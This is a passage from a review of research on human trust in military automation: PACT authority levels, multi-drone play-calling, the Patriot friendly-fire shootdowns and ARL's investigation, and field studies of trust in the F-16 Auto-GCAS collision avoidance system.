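Taylor and colleagues proposed how levels should change for three kinds of disorientation. In the table, an arrow marks a change the computer would make under rules the pilot had agreed to.

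| Task | Pilot unaware of being disoriented | Pilot aware and trying to cope | Pilot aware but unable to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering control of the aircraft | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
| Avoiding the ground | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 4 |
| Replanning the mission | No change | 1 → 2 | 2 → 4 |
| Using countermeasures | 3 | 3 → 4 | 4 |

The scheme gives least protection to a pilot who doesn't know she is disoriented, which Taylor and colleagues consider the most dangerous case. Because she feels fine, her heart rate and brain activity look normal, so the computer has to detect the problem from the aircraft's flight path. It then raises ground avoidance only to level 3, which requires her approval even though she thinks nothing is wrong. The proposal relies on a prominent warning, such as a voice telling her to pull up, to convince her in time. Auto-GCAS avoids this problem by pulling up without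 the pilot's permission.

At the other extreme, level 4 preserves the pilot's authority in name only, because an unconscious pilot can't revoke anything. Taylor and colleagues still preferred to keep a conscious pilot involved, because they worried that a pilot who hands over control loses track of the situation, takes back control late and gradually loses skill.

These proposals came from analysis and from working through a storyboard of a difficult mission. That can expose gaps in a design, but it doesn't measure how a frightened or confused pilot would respond. Taylor and colleagues cite US Air Force figures of 60 deaths and more than $1.4 billion in losses from disorientation between 1991 and 2000. Their suggestion that the system could prevent all of these deaths and losses assumes that it would work in every case.

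### One pilot directing several aircraft

QinetiQ also tested how one person could delegate work to several uncrewed aircraft. The Engineer's *Autonomy at Qinetiq* describes an early flight demonstration in which an operator directed a mock ground attack by a group of simulated aircraft and a converted BAC One-Eleven airliner, which stood in for an uncrewed aircraft. QinetiQ then fitted a Tornado fighter with controls for the group, and *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* reports that the company planned for a fast-jet pilot to use them in early 2007.

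The Tornado trials took place that March. According to FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial of possible future*, the pilot managed the airliner and three simulated aircraft from a modified cockpit. The pilot ordered the group to search an area and attack simulated moving targets. The software organised the group, steered the airliner through its autopilot and sent simulated pictures of possible threats back to the Tornado.

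AVweb's *Five Aircraft, One Pilot* reports that the pilot kept the final decision on using weapons. On the PACT scale, the search was close to level 5, while weapon release stayed at level 3 or below. Software planned the mission and steered a real aircraft, but three of the four uncrewed aircraft were simulated, and Innovations Report's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple unmanned aircraft* notes that a safety crew stayed aboard the airliner.

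QinetiQ's technical leader, David Walker, told The Engineer in *Flight plan* that his team wanted to see how controlling the other aircraft affected the Tornado pilot's own workload. Experiments on supervising uncrewed vehicles generally find that adding vehicles increases the operator's workload and reduces situation awareness, with mixed effects on performance. A few successful sorties by a test pilot who is not under fire can show that the arrangement is possible, but not that an ordinary pilot could manage it in combat. GeoConnexion's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple UAV* (2007) carried an announcement from QinetiQ, the system's developer, that called the trial a success and a first.

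Dstl continued to fund the idea through its research programme on autonomy for uncrewed aircraft, in which QinetiQ led a team with BAE Systems and Thales in 2012. Unmanned Systems Technology's *QinetiQ hosts UAV autonomy research programme trial* (2012) describes software that would carry out routine tasks on several aircraft at once and let the pilot concentrate on the mission. More recently, Janes reported that BAE Systems and QinetiQ had tested control of drones from a Typhoon fighter entirely in simulation, with live trials expected in 2026. QinetiQ and Dstl have also flown a crewed jet with an autonomous jet drone, after a year of simulations and preparatory flights.

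### Play-calling

The American approach takes its name from American football, in which a team rehearses plays so that a short call is enough to start one. Each player knows the play's goal and adapts to what the opponents do. In the early 2000s, Christopher Miller and his colleagues applied this idea to uncrewed vehicles in research for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Their "Playbook" gave the operator and the software a shared model of possible tasks and goals, so that the software would interpret a short command as the operator intended.

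An operator who calls a play without adding anything lets the machine use whatever method it judges best, provided that the result still counts as that play. She can also be more specific. In a play for watching a building, she might

- state only the goal, such as keeping the entrance in view;
- give all or part of the plan, such as sending two drones by separate routes;
- rule something out, such as flying over the school;
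- insist on something, such as using the quietest drone; or
- set priorities, such as staying hidden even if it takes longer.

A play specifies what the machine should do, while a PACT level sets whether it needs permission, so an operator could call a play and also require the machine to wait for her approval before it starts. The two approaches also share some origins. Taylor and colleagues drew on a US Army programme for an electronic assistant to helicopter pilots, which gave them the idea of assigning tasks to the computer as one would to a skilled crew member.

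*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested play-calling in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using automated plays, steering the robots by setting waypoints, or combining the two. The researchers concluded that flexible delegation improved performance. The game is a fair test of coordinating several robots under pressure, but as in most laboratory tasks, participants had little at stake.

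Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argued that delegation which operators can adjust may improve situation awareness, spread workload more evenly and help people use automation more accurately. The argument depends partly on operators being able to vary how much effort they put into an instruction. An operator under attack can call a play in a word, while one with ten minutes to spare can specify the route. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, went further, proposing that an interface should offer all the flexibility of a human supervisor. However, more options also give operators more to learn and more chances to give an instruction that the machine interprets differently than they intended.

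### The IMPACT control station

The IMPACT control station used play-calling to control aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) gives the example of an operator who calls a play for air surveillance of a building. An intelligent agent recommends a vehicle by comparing factors such as travel time and fuel use, and a separate algorithm optimises the plan, so the operator doesn't have to work out which drone is nearest or draw its route.

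Handing over these details makes the agent's mistakes harder to notice, because an operator who has only named a building has no route of her own to compare with the agent's. The IMPACT transparency experiments suggest that a good explanation can partly make up for this, but they compared only ways of presenting the agent's advice. To find out whether calling plays is better than steering the vehicles, researchers would need to have operators do both, as the capture-the-flag experiments did.

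### Who should adjust the machine's authority?

Fixed authority is the simplest to learn because the machine always has the same powers, so a pilot always knows whether she or the machine is releasing the chaff. But a level that suits a quiet patrol may overload her in an attack, or leave her with so little to do that she stops paying attention.

An operator who adjusts the level of automation herself should know what it is, but changing it is one more task. That may be why the military aviators in a study by Ranes and colleagues didn't report a lower workload when they used automation more. Deciding when to hand over a task and then watching the machine do it could have taken up some of the effort they saved.

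A machine that adjusts its own authority can help operators without being asked. Experiments connected with the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme supported this approach. In simulated reconnaissance missions, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles alongside other tasks. Automation that adapted during the mission improved performance, balanced workload and increased situation awareness. However, better average performance doesn't show that operators relied on the machine at the right moments, because they may simply have had more help.

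Machine-adjusted authority also adds a new source of error, because the system has to detect when the operator needs help. If it misclassifies concentration as overload, it may take a task away from a pilot who is doing it well. She may then duplicate the work or assume that the machine is doing something it has already handed back. PACT reduces this risk by limiting the computer to changes that the pilot has agreed to and by displaying the current level of authority. Pilots can still be surprised when a rule they have forgotten takes effect.

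*The role of trust in teaming humans and machines* (2022), by QinetiQ human factors specialist Caren Soper, reports that the company found adaptive authority to have "considerable merit from a user perspective". Soper gives no figures or description of the test, so the claim rests on QinetiQ's word, and users may like an arrangement that does little for their performance. She also recommends keeping the operator involved in some way, and giving machines names, genders and human voices to increase trust. Like the word "teammate" in Shaw's experiment, such features could raise trust without improving the machine.

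### HATAS and what Britain has published

In 2021, Dstl and QinetiQ announced a larger project, Human Autonomy Teaming for Adaptive Systems (HATAS). According to QinetiQ's *Preparing for a future of Human Autonomy*, Dstl funded the project and led it jointly with QinetiQ, with Diem Analytics, Montvieux and Thales as partners. Service personnel and Dstl scientists were to try out ideas in tabletop exercises, then in simulation and eventually in live experiments, but the announcement reports no results. QinetiQ described adjustable autonomy as the current goal and HATAS as preparation for a later generation of systems that would adapt and anticipate.

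The British work is unevenly documented. Taylor and colleagues published PACT in enough detail for other laboratories to examine its levels and rules. QinetiQ's trials with several aircraft reached the public largely through company statements and trade reports, which describe the equipment and missions much more fully than the effects on the pilot. Outsiders can learn from these what the companies built, but they need workload scores and records of good and bad decisions to judge whether delegation helped.

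### Medics and an undisclosed AI

In October 2025, Dstl and DARPA ran a trial at Colchester and Brize Norton to study willingness to delegate decisions to AI in battlefield medicine. It used methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme, which investigates whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. Dstl described the trial in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026.

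Participants began with desktop triage scenarios that had no single correct answer. The researchers measured how much weight each person gave to a patient's likely quality and length of life, whether they would treat a victim before an injured attacker, and whether they favoured patients from a similar military background. Participants then dealt with simulated mass casualties in virtual reality, where an AI imitated a lead medic whose priorities matched or differed from theirs. Each participant reviewed the medic's decisions and judged whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them. The researchers revealed that the medic was an AI only after the exercise.

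Hiding the AI kept participants' general views of machines from influencing their answers, so a difference between the two conditions would be easier to attribute to shared priorities. But participants thought they were judging a person. The medics might well have answered differently if they had known it was an AI, since AFRL's lending games gave mixed evidence on whether people judge robots more harshly than humans.

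The trial also requires a different idea of calibrated trust. Triage had no correct answer, so participants could judge the AI only by whether they agreed with it, whereas an operator who accepts a drone's label for a vehicle can later find out whether it was right. Agreement is an unsafe guide if the medic's priorities are wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. A medic who favours her own side might readily delegate to an AI that does the same, and the resulting order of treatment would break that rule.

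Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will let medics triage and treat larger groups faster. Its March 2026 account didn't include results, but Dstl said the analysis would contribute to its continuing research on human-AI teaming and decision-making.

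## Field studies of systems in service: Patriot and Auto-GCAS

Misplaced trust in a system in service can lead to deaths, but researchers can't control the system's mistakes or choose which operators use which version. This makes it harder to establish why operators trust a system as much as they do. Two field studies concern systems whose users erred in opposite directions. Crews of the Army's Patriot air-defence missile system relied on it too much, while some F-16 units at first flew without turning on Auto-GCAS, which pulls a diving fighter away from the ground.

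### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

A Patriot crew sits in a van and watches symbols for tracks, the Army's term for objects that the radar is following. The computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the battery to fire. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which resembles level 4 on the British PACT scale.

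John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at ARL, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Leaving that battle to a computer was reasonable, but Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

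In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army ended the war confident in the system.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

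After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Patriot then reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, overseeing the batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

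### The Army Research Laboratory's investigation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked ARL how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He already suspected them of what he called "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory named the work the Patriot Vigilance project and assigned it to Hawley.

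Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading records from the official boards of inquiry, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate. They did not give crews a trust questionnaire or run an experiment. Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of what each operator had done, so the team's causal account covered the whole branch.

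According to Hawley, the trouble began when designers automated tasks without working out what would be left for the operators, whether people could do it, or how to train them. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes, and the Army assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The test findings did not reach operators' training or procedures.

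Patriot units had developed a culture that Hawley summed up as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews trained largely through rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the positions that controlled firing. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley concluded that the crews had misused the automation, but he put most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

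*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) sets out the general theory behind this account. Automation turns an operator into a supervisor, who watches the machine and has to step in when it fails. People are poor at watching for long periods, and they may step in late and out of practice, as the designers of PACT feared pilots would.

The 2005 report grew out of an unpublished paper that Hawley wrote in 1992, when he tried without success to persuade developers to be cautious with the automatic mode. An Army publication, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), also addressed human control of such systems. A member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. A prediction made 11 years in advance is better evidence than an explanation fitted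 to the facts afterwards. But an investigator who has waited a decade to be proved right may notice the confirming facts first, and outsiders can't easily check for this because the reports of the boards of inquiry are classified.

### Was it uncritical trust?

The evidence for uncritical trust is good for the branch as a whole and weaker for the individual shootdowns. Two of the 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. In signal detection terms, the record contains nine hits and two false alarms but no count of correct rejections, the tracks that crews rightly left alone, so it can't show how well crews separated good classifications from bad ones. Crews may have checked the classifications just as little in the nine correct engagements as in the two wrong ones.

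Over-trust only partly explains the F/A-18 case. Commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer trusted the system to fire by itself. The tactical director either did not know or forgot that "ready" meant "fire" while the batteries were in automatic mode. This was a failure of situation awareness about the machine's settings, and a crew with perfectly calibrated trust in the computer's classifications could have made the same mistake.

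Trust may still have mattered in the seconds after launch. A board of inquiry concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board had relied on hindsight. He doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

### Training and staffing

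Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) tried to quantify the claim that the Army trained its Patriot crews too briefly. For *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, they asked experts how long an American newcomer took to qualify, and compared the answers with qualification times in Israel's Patriot force and among the US Federal Aviation Administration's long-distance air traffic controllers. In a Patriot van, a tactical control officer works with an enlisted tactical control assistant.

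| Job | Time to qualify | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | Four months of Patriot courses, then as little as four months on the job |
| US Patriot assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as four months on the job |
| Israeli Patriot assistant | 10 to 18 months | Two courses, with 4 to 12 months in a unit between them |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Service as an assistant, officer training, then a further year in a unit and a tactics course |
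| US air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years of apprenticeship |

More than half of the American assistant's 19 weeks of training covered maintenance, leaving under ten weeks to learn to fight an air battle. The team cites research suggesting that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

The team concluded that the Israelis and the air traffic authority prepare candidates for more than three times as long as the Americans do. This is true of officers and controllers, but the Israeli assistant's 10 to 18 months is at most twice the American figure. The Israeli officer's 31 months also include a general course for officers and much ordinary unit service. The difference is still real for officers, who had the least time to prepare on the American side. Even so, the comparison can't show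 that an Israeli crew would have recognised the Tornado. Longer training gives people the chance to learn when a machine is wrong only if it includes examples of the machine's errors.

Staffing made the problem worse. According to Hawley, after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Routine reassignments then moved operators out of air-battle jobs before they became proficient. He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

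### What the laboratory recommended

In October 2004 Hawley's team recommended to Vane that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the computer, made the firing decisions, and that it require more expertise of crews. A month later the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, independently reviewed Patriot and asked for more human control over engagements and for training with confusing scenarios and surprises.

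According to the 2006 training report, training should teach crews how reliable the system is, why it fails, and under what circumstances, so they can calibrate their trust to the situation. Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators could always do this under pressure, and they asked for more research.

They also warned against simply adding the 2003 incidents to the training scenarios. Crews who practise a false missile track often enough will learn to spot that fault and will no longer be surprised by it, but the next failure may look quite different.

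### What the Army did

After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. The restriction replaced misuse of one part of the system with disuse of the whole system. The Air Force still held the firing authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

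The Army developed new software to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. It also added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, where a larger team with a fuller picture of the airspace would make firing decisions instead of a two-person crew in a van. The Army ran an operational test of both in 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated human performance.

Before the test began, the team reported that soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, according to Hawley, simulated friendly aircraft were still lost "all-too-frequently" under conditions similar to those of 2003. Testers rewrote scenarios to avoid exposing the crews' weaknesses, which made it difficult to tell whether the new design helped. The Army's evaluation centre found that the software required more of operators than the current training standard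 prepared them for. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly left out the human problems.

Part of the reason was bureaucratic. If a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to submit a plan for correcting it, and the evaluators track progress. But if the test shows that soldiers can't use the equipment properly, the commands that run schools and units are responsible, and the evaluators judged that they had no power to demand a plan from those commands. They could label a problem a training issue in their reports and pass it on, but nobody had to act on it.

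Hawley's team also reviewed two decades of earlier human-factors assessments of Patriot. These concentrated on controls, displays and operators' opinions, but none discussed whether people could still supervise the system effectively. Hawley also criticizes his own profession. He points out that operators new to a system can't tell an evaluator what they don't know about it, so questionnaires alone would probably have missed the problem.

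By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right, which Hawley considered the most important change. It had added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. It had also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, though the 2006 report had cautioned that this would not be enough. But courses were not substantially longer, operators still moved on too soon, and operational tests still produced similar incidents when events did not follow the script. Hawley is the main source for both this assessment and the recommendations, so he was in effect judging how well the Army had followed his own advice.

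### Auto-GCAS and the nuisance budget

The Air Force had the opposite worry about Auto-GCAS. Pilots can turn it off, and experience with earlier warning systems suggested that some would. Air Force Magazine counts six such systems on the F-16 before Auto-GCAS, none of which changed the accident rate. They could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness, and their premature warnings annoyed other pilots, some of whom ignored them or switched them off. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

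Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the computer calculates that a recovery is about to become impossible, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Its designers' first priority was that it do no harm, their second that it not impede the mission, and their third that it prevent collisions. They were therefore prepared to let it fail to prevent some crashes if preventing them meant interfering with ordinary flying.

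The developers of Auto-GCAS had to find out when a recovery starts to feel like interference to pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how a joint American and Swedish effort did this in 1997. Pilots flew towards terrain at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

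The researchers found that pilots accepted a recovery if it used most of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed. This interval, called the nuisance budget, begins when a recovery stops feeling premature and ends when the aircraft would only just clear the ground even with the hardest possible pull.

Earlier systems had used height above the ground, which doesn't work well for a fighter. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 385 metres in 1.5 seconds. In a 10-degree dive it loses about 67 metres of height in that time, and in a 60-degree dive about 334 metres. A single height margin would therefore interrupt the shallow dive far too early or the steep one too late.

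The engineers used the 1.5 seconds as an allowance for error. The computer has only estimates of the aircraft's position, the terrain's height and how quickly the aircraft will respond, so it has to begin each recovery a little early. If these uncertainties add up to 0.6 seconds, the computer starts the recovery 0.6 seconds before the last possible moment, which is late enough that the pilot wouldn't consider it premature. If they added up to two seconds, the designers would have to choose between annoying pilots with early recoveries and sometimes hitting the ground.

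Published accounts differ on when Auto-GCAS activates. In the 2014 conference paper *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as the moment of activation. Amy Burns, AFRL's programme manager, told Air Force Magazine that the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. Burns's figure fits better with how the engineers used the 1.5 seconds, because they would have no reason to treat that time as an allowance if the system always activated at the start of it.

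### The chevrons and the 15 test pilots

Auto-GCAS also shows the pilot when it is about to act. Two chevrons appear on the head-up display and move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, and the computer takes over when they meet. In the SAT model's terms, this is a level 3 display reduced to a single symbol, which the pilot can read without looking away from the ground.

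Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led the first research on trust in Auto-GCAS between 2012 and 2014, with AFOSR funding. His team surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The interviews lasted 20 minutes to an hour, and the researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts.

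Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that pilots trusted the system mainly because it did not produce nuisance activations. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly in tests, because the chevrons let them anticipate its activation, and because the recovery was the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. Koltai and colleagues report that some pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS even before flying it, because they thought highly of the engineers.

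The test pilots' good relations with the engineers helped the design, but they also made these pilots unrepresentative of the rest of the Air Force. Line pilots have never met the engineers and did not help set the nuisance budget. The study also included no pilots who had rejected the system, so it could not compare them with those who had accepted it. It identified plausible reasons for trust, but measuring how much each reason mattered would require a larger group of line pilots.

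The researchers noticed that the chevrons, by showing a pilot exactly how close she is to an automatic recovery, could let her fly closer to the ground than she otherwise would, using a safety device as a combat aid. Lyons and colleagues treated this as misuse because the designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) later found from interviews with F-16 pilots that the chevrons could change how pilots flew.

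### Three years with F-16 pilots

The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS on its later F-16s in September 2014. AFRL started a field study the following year, which Lachance (2015) announced in an Air Force press release, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*. Researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and to survey pilots online. Lyons summarised the results from 2015 to 2018 in his 2021 briefing, based on a sample of about 500 F-16 pilots.

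| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high throughout |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with much confusion | Growing, as the system became predictable | Good, with the system part of pilot training |
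| Saves and stories | Good and bad stories; an early save raised trust | A student's save, caught on video, was the turning point | The student's video was famous; a save of a student and instructor added to it |
| Chevrons | Popular | Predictable | Part of training and operations for strafing (gun attacks on ground targets) |
| Complaints | Early errors; some units flew with the system off | A new kind of nuisance activation | A correction for the nuisance was on its way |

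Lyons does not define the activation rate, but it is almost certainly the share of pilots who had ever experienced an automatic recovery, because a third of all flights could not plausibly have needed a last-second rescue. In the first survey, about 12% of respondents reported having experienced an automatic recovery.

On this reading, the rate would rise even if the system became no more active, because pilots stay in the count after their first activation. If 12% of the pilots without an activation had their first each year, the totals after one, two and three years would be 12%, 23% and 32%, close to what Lyons reports. The rate also includes nuisance activations, so it can't be used as a count of saves.

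### How stories, a video and design changes worked on trust

In its first year, Auto-GCAS made errors that pilots did not understand. Lyons found that the explanation pilots received made a large difference to their trust. Ho and colleagues found that pilots' trust could survive faults they attributed to hardware. Without an explanation, a false recovery gives a pilot reason to doubt everything the system does, but a pilot who learns that a broken component caused it can go on trusting the system's calculations.

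Stories of saves spread quickly through the small community of pilots. In a letter quoted by Air Force Magazine, the second pilot saved by the system told the AFRL team that he had personally known the two F-16 pilots who had most recently died by flying into the ground, and that Auto-GCAS might have prevented both deaths. Such testimony affects other pilots in a way that a reliability figure does not, and the student's video went further by letting them watch a rescue.

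A video of a rescue is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. It shows that the system can save a pilot but not how often it fails to, and only rescued pilots can tell their stories in person. Enthusiasm for Auto-GCAS may well have been justified, since its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident in the historical record. But such videos and stories would also have raised trust in a less reliable system, though perhaps more slowly.

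From the second year, instructors also had pilots use the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which starts the recovery when the pilot presses a button. This let them learn what the recovery felt like without coming within a second of hitting the ground.

Lyons says his group helped engineers improve the system and passed on data about activations, which the Air Force had largely not known about outside flight tests. According to Lachance, the field study went to the F-16 programme's safety office, Air Combat Command's safety office, the Air Force Flight Test Center, AFRL's Air Systems Directorate and the team planning collision avoidance for the F-35. This is a clearer route from researchers to engineers than most laboratory studies have.

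The sources do not list which design changes came from the study. The best candidate is the correction for the new kind of nuisance activation. Pilots complained of the problem in the second year, and the correction was on its way in the third. The dates are consistent with the interviews having prompted it, but pilots also have their own channels for reporting faults. The claim that the research improved the system therefore depends on AFRL's own account.

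### Testing the explanation

Lyons attributes the rise in trust to good performance, visible saves and better understanding. Several other things changed over the same three years, and without a comparison group the study could not separate their effects.

Survey responses fell by 46%, from 142 to 77, and interviews fell by 39%. Lyons does not report how many pilots took part in more than one year, so the loss of doubters could account for a good part of the rise in trust. In a hypothetical case, 57 of the first 142 respondents (40%) trust the system. If nobody changes their mind and the 65 people missing from the last survey are all doubters, 57 of the remaining 77 (74%) trust it. The loss of doubters alone could not have made trust universal in this example.

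Pilots chose whether to answer, and those who cared about the subject were more likely to do so. This may have attracted critics in the first year and admirers in the third. The interviewers also belonged to the laboratory that helped develop the system. According to Lachance's release, the researchers hoped to see more news reports of saves, which is understandable but not neutral.

The pilot population also changed. By the third year, newcomers were learning about Auto-GCAS as a normal part of training, and some had never flown an F-16 without it. The average could have risen because younger pilots replaced older ones who never came to trust the system. Test pilots had told Koltai and colleagues that the younger generation accepted automation more readily, but the researchers did not test this.

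The system was also improving while researchers measured pilots' trust in it. Pilots complained less about early errors and expected the remaining nuisances to go away. Well-calibrated trust should rise as a system improves, but the improvement makes it impossible to say how much of the rise came from the stories and how much from the system becoming more trustworthy.

At the request of Air Combat Command, the researchers also sampled 70 pilots of the F-22, which received a different version of the system. It used the same recovery manoeuvres but triggered them at a preset height, without scanning the terrain. Whether trust rose equally among F-22 pilots would have helped show if the shared stories or the F-16's design mattered more, but Lyons's briefing gives only the F-16 results.

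Despite these doubts, the broad change is credible. Surveys and interviews moved in the same direction, and pilots gave specific reasons that match the design history and the earlier work with test pilots. It is less clear that the very high trust of the third year was calibrated. By then, units had built the chevrons into strafing, the kind of use that Lyons and colleagues had warned about in 2015. This may help pilots judge a dangerous dive, but it may also lead them to press attacks lower because they expect a rescue. The study did not measure how low they flew.

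### The F-35 and the number of saves

Soon after the F-16 received the system, Air Force Magazine expected the F-35 to follow in about 2024. Lyons lists similar studies with F-35 and helicopter pilots but gives no findings from either. F-35 pilots would be useful to study because they would have heard about the F-16 saves before they flew with the system. If their trust began high, that would suggest that reputation carries over from one aircraft to another and that the difficult first year need not be repeated.

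The count of saves is also out of date. Burns's figure, which comes from the laboratory that developed Auto-GCAS, is two pilots saved within four months of the system entering service. Lyons mentions later saves but gives no total. A total would help pilots decide how far to trust the system only if they also knew how many crashes had happened with Auto-GCAS switched on.

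## Live exercises with soldiers, robotic vehicles and autonomous aircraft

ARL began investigating Patriot crews' trust about 20 years after the Army had fielded the system, when its design and the crews' habits were hard to change. In a live exercise, researchers can watch soldiers use a machine before the Army decides whether to buy it, but the machine is usually unfinished and may break down. Most of the Army's live-exercise studies were part of or contributed to the Human Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program, which also did much of its work in simulators.

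### Seven soldiers and three vehicles

The programme planned for a crew of seven to ride in one vehicle and control two robotic ones. Two soldiers would operate each of the three vehicles, typically one driving and one handling the weapon, and the seventh would command. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes a laboratory that ARL built with 14 crew stations, enough for two such crews. The stations ran the same control software as the Army's prototype vehicles, while another program simulated the terrain and the vehicles' sensors.

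The programme's first milestone, due by the end of September 2019, was a 25% increase in how well a crew understood the robots' actions, intentions, goals and reasoning. ARL scientists and contractors planned to add four things to the control software: a route planner with a display for comparing routes, sound and touch cues, a system that turned laser scans of the surroundings into touch signals, and guides for keeping vehicles in formation. They would then compare how crews performed with the old and new software. A relative target is easier to reach from a low starting point. A crew that initially answered 40% of questions about its robots correctly would need to reach 50%, while a crew that started at 80% would need to reach 100%.

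The team next planned to install the remaining features in a crewed demonstrator vehicle, according to the U.S. Army press release *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles*, which is the only source for this plan.

### Two officers' experience

Because robotic combat vehicles had no experienced crews to consult, Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) interviewed two Army majors about existing vehicles for *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. One had led tank and scout platoons, and the other had ten years' experience as an infantry officer. Both said they had generally avoided looking at the digital map in their vehicles during operations because its icons were hard to read and slow to update, and the touchscreen was difficult to use on rough ground. They relied on a GPS device, a paper map and the radio instead.

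The officers' habits could cause problems for the seven-person crew, because each member would have up to three screens and would see a robot's surroundings mainly through them. One officer also said that when part of the information from a computer system proved wrong or confusing, they would switch off or ignore the whole source. This is a stronger reaction than that of Shaw's students, who rated three good drones lower because a fourth was faulty. An officer who rejects a source this way can't be misled by it again but also loses its correct reports.

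Huang and colleagues also point out that a commander who sees a robot leave its planned route may not know whether the software or a soldier is steering it, so the commander can't tell which of them to doubt. Questionnaires about trust in the robot don't capture this problem.

Neither officer had commanded robots, and both spoke as platoon leaders, so the interviews gave little information about drivers' and gunners' needs. Interviews with two people can suggest what an experiment should test, but they can't show how common those people's habits are.

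### Cadets on a virtual gunnery range

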